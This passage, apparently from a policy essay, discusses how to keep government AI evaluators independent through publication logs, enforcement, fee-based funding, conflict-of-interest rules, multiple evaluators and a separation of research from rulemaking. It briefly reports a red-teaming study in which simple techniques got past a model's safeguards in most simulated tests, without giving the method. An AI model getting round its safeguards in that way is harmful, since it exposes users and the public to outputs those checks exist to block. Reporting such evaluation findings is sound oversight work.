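The developer could use the same procedure to protect trade secrets or gain time to fix a problem. The log matters most, because Congress can ask about a missing report only if it knows that the report exists. If the unit had kept such a log, anyone could have seen in June how many assessments of American models were waiting for publication.

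Someone also has to enforce the duty. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the White House's voluntary testing framework, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A statutory deadline with a reviewer already in place would be harder to evade than a general right to request documents.

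Separate funding can protect a research body from politicians or companies, depending on where the money comes from. Politicians can weaken the body by cutting its budget, without dismissing anyone. AIP notes that the White House proposed halving the National Science Foundation's budget and made a similar proposal for the following cycle. Funding the body for several years at a time slows such cuts. To reduce dependence on companies, a legislature can charge every large developer a compulsory fee, set by a formula that test results can't affect. American nuclear operators pay fees that cover most of their regulator's budget, although Congress still decides how much the regulator may spend. Compulsory fees are safer than donations or free computing, which a company can withdraw if it dislikes a finding.

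Conflict rules are for company influence, and they work best when they match the kind of tie:

| Tie to a developer | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Shares or options | Sell them, or stay out of decisions that affect their value |
| Recent employment | No work on that developer's models for a fixed period |
| A job under discussion | Disclose it at once and step aside |
| A spouse or partner who works for it or sits on its board | Someone else handles that developer |
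| Shared views about risk | No exclusion, but a team with a range of views |

If applied strictly, such rules would remove many of the people who understand frontier models, so a small unit may have to let someone with ties to a company explain a system while others judge it. The rules also need an administrator independent of the minister. Otherwise a government can use them for political control, removing someone it dislikes because of a past employer while overlooking the same history in someone it prefers.

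Having more than one evaluator helps protect the research from both politicians and companies. If American officials suppress a report, a British one may still appear. UK AISI published its own results for GLM-5.2, so the public doesn't depend on CAISI for information about that model. Company research can help in the same way. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and reported that its own safeguarded models resisted the same attacks, so the government's separate assessment of GLM-5.3 is especially useful for judging how far to trust Anthropic's findings.

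A second evaluation adds less when it shares methods or staff with the first. If two teams each miss a flaw 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If they use the same test, both could miss it close to 30 per cent of the time. A joint assessment, such as the one of Kimi K3, saves effort but counts as one opinion.

Governments can also restrict one another's evaluators. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, because the companies are American. If the American review took up most of the time before release, AISI would have less chance to find something the first team had missed. A second evaluator is therefore a stronger safeguard if it has its own legal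 right to access the model, as the EU's AI Office has for models on the European market.

### Can researchers help write rules and stay neutral?

Researchers may also lose their neutrality by helping to write rules, and none of these safeguards prevents that. A researcher who persuaded a regulator to require 100 attempts in a test has staked their reputation on that number, and may be slow to accept later work showing that 20 are enough. Companies may also treat every later finding from the same team as an argument for stricter rules and become less willing to share data. AISI's distance from regulatory decisions probably helps it avoid these problems.

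If the research is completely separate from rulemaking, however, the people writing the rules may misunderstand it or fail to use it, as happened with the FAA's studies of pilots' reactions. A lawyer working alone on a rule about AI tests might not know that the rule has to specify the version of the model and the tools.

Regulators can separate research, rulemaking and evaluation while still letting researchers and drafters work together. Researchers would publish a finding, with its uncertainty, before any discussion of what to do about it. They could then tell the drafters which proposed wordings a company could satisfy without making its model safer. Officials would choose and sign the rule, and a different team would later check whether it had worked. A small regulator without a second team could pay a university or an outside evaluator to check. The researchers who proposed the rule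 should hand over their data and have no say in what the reviewers conclude.
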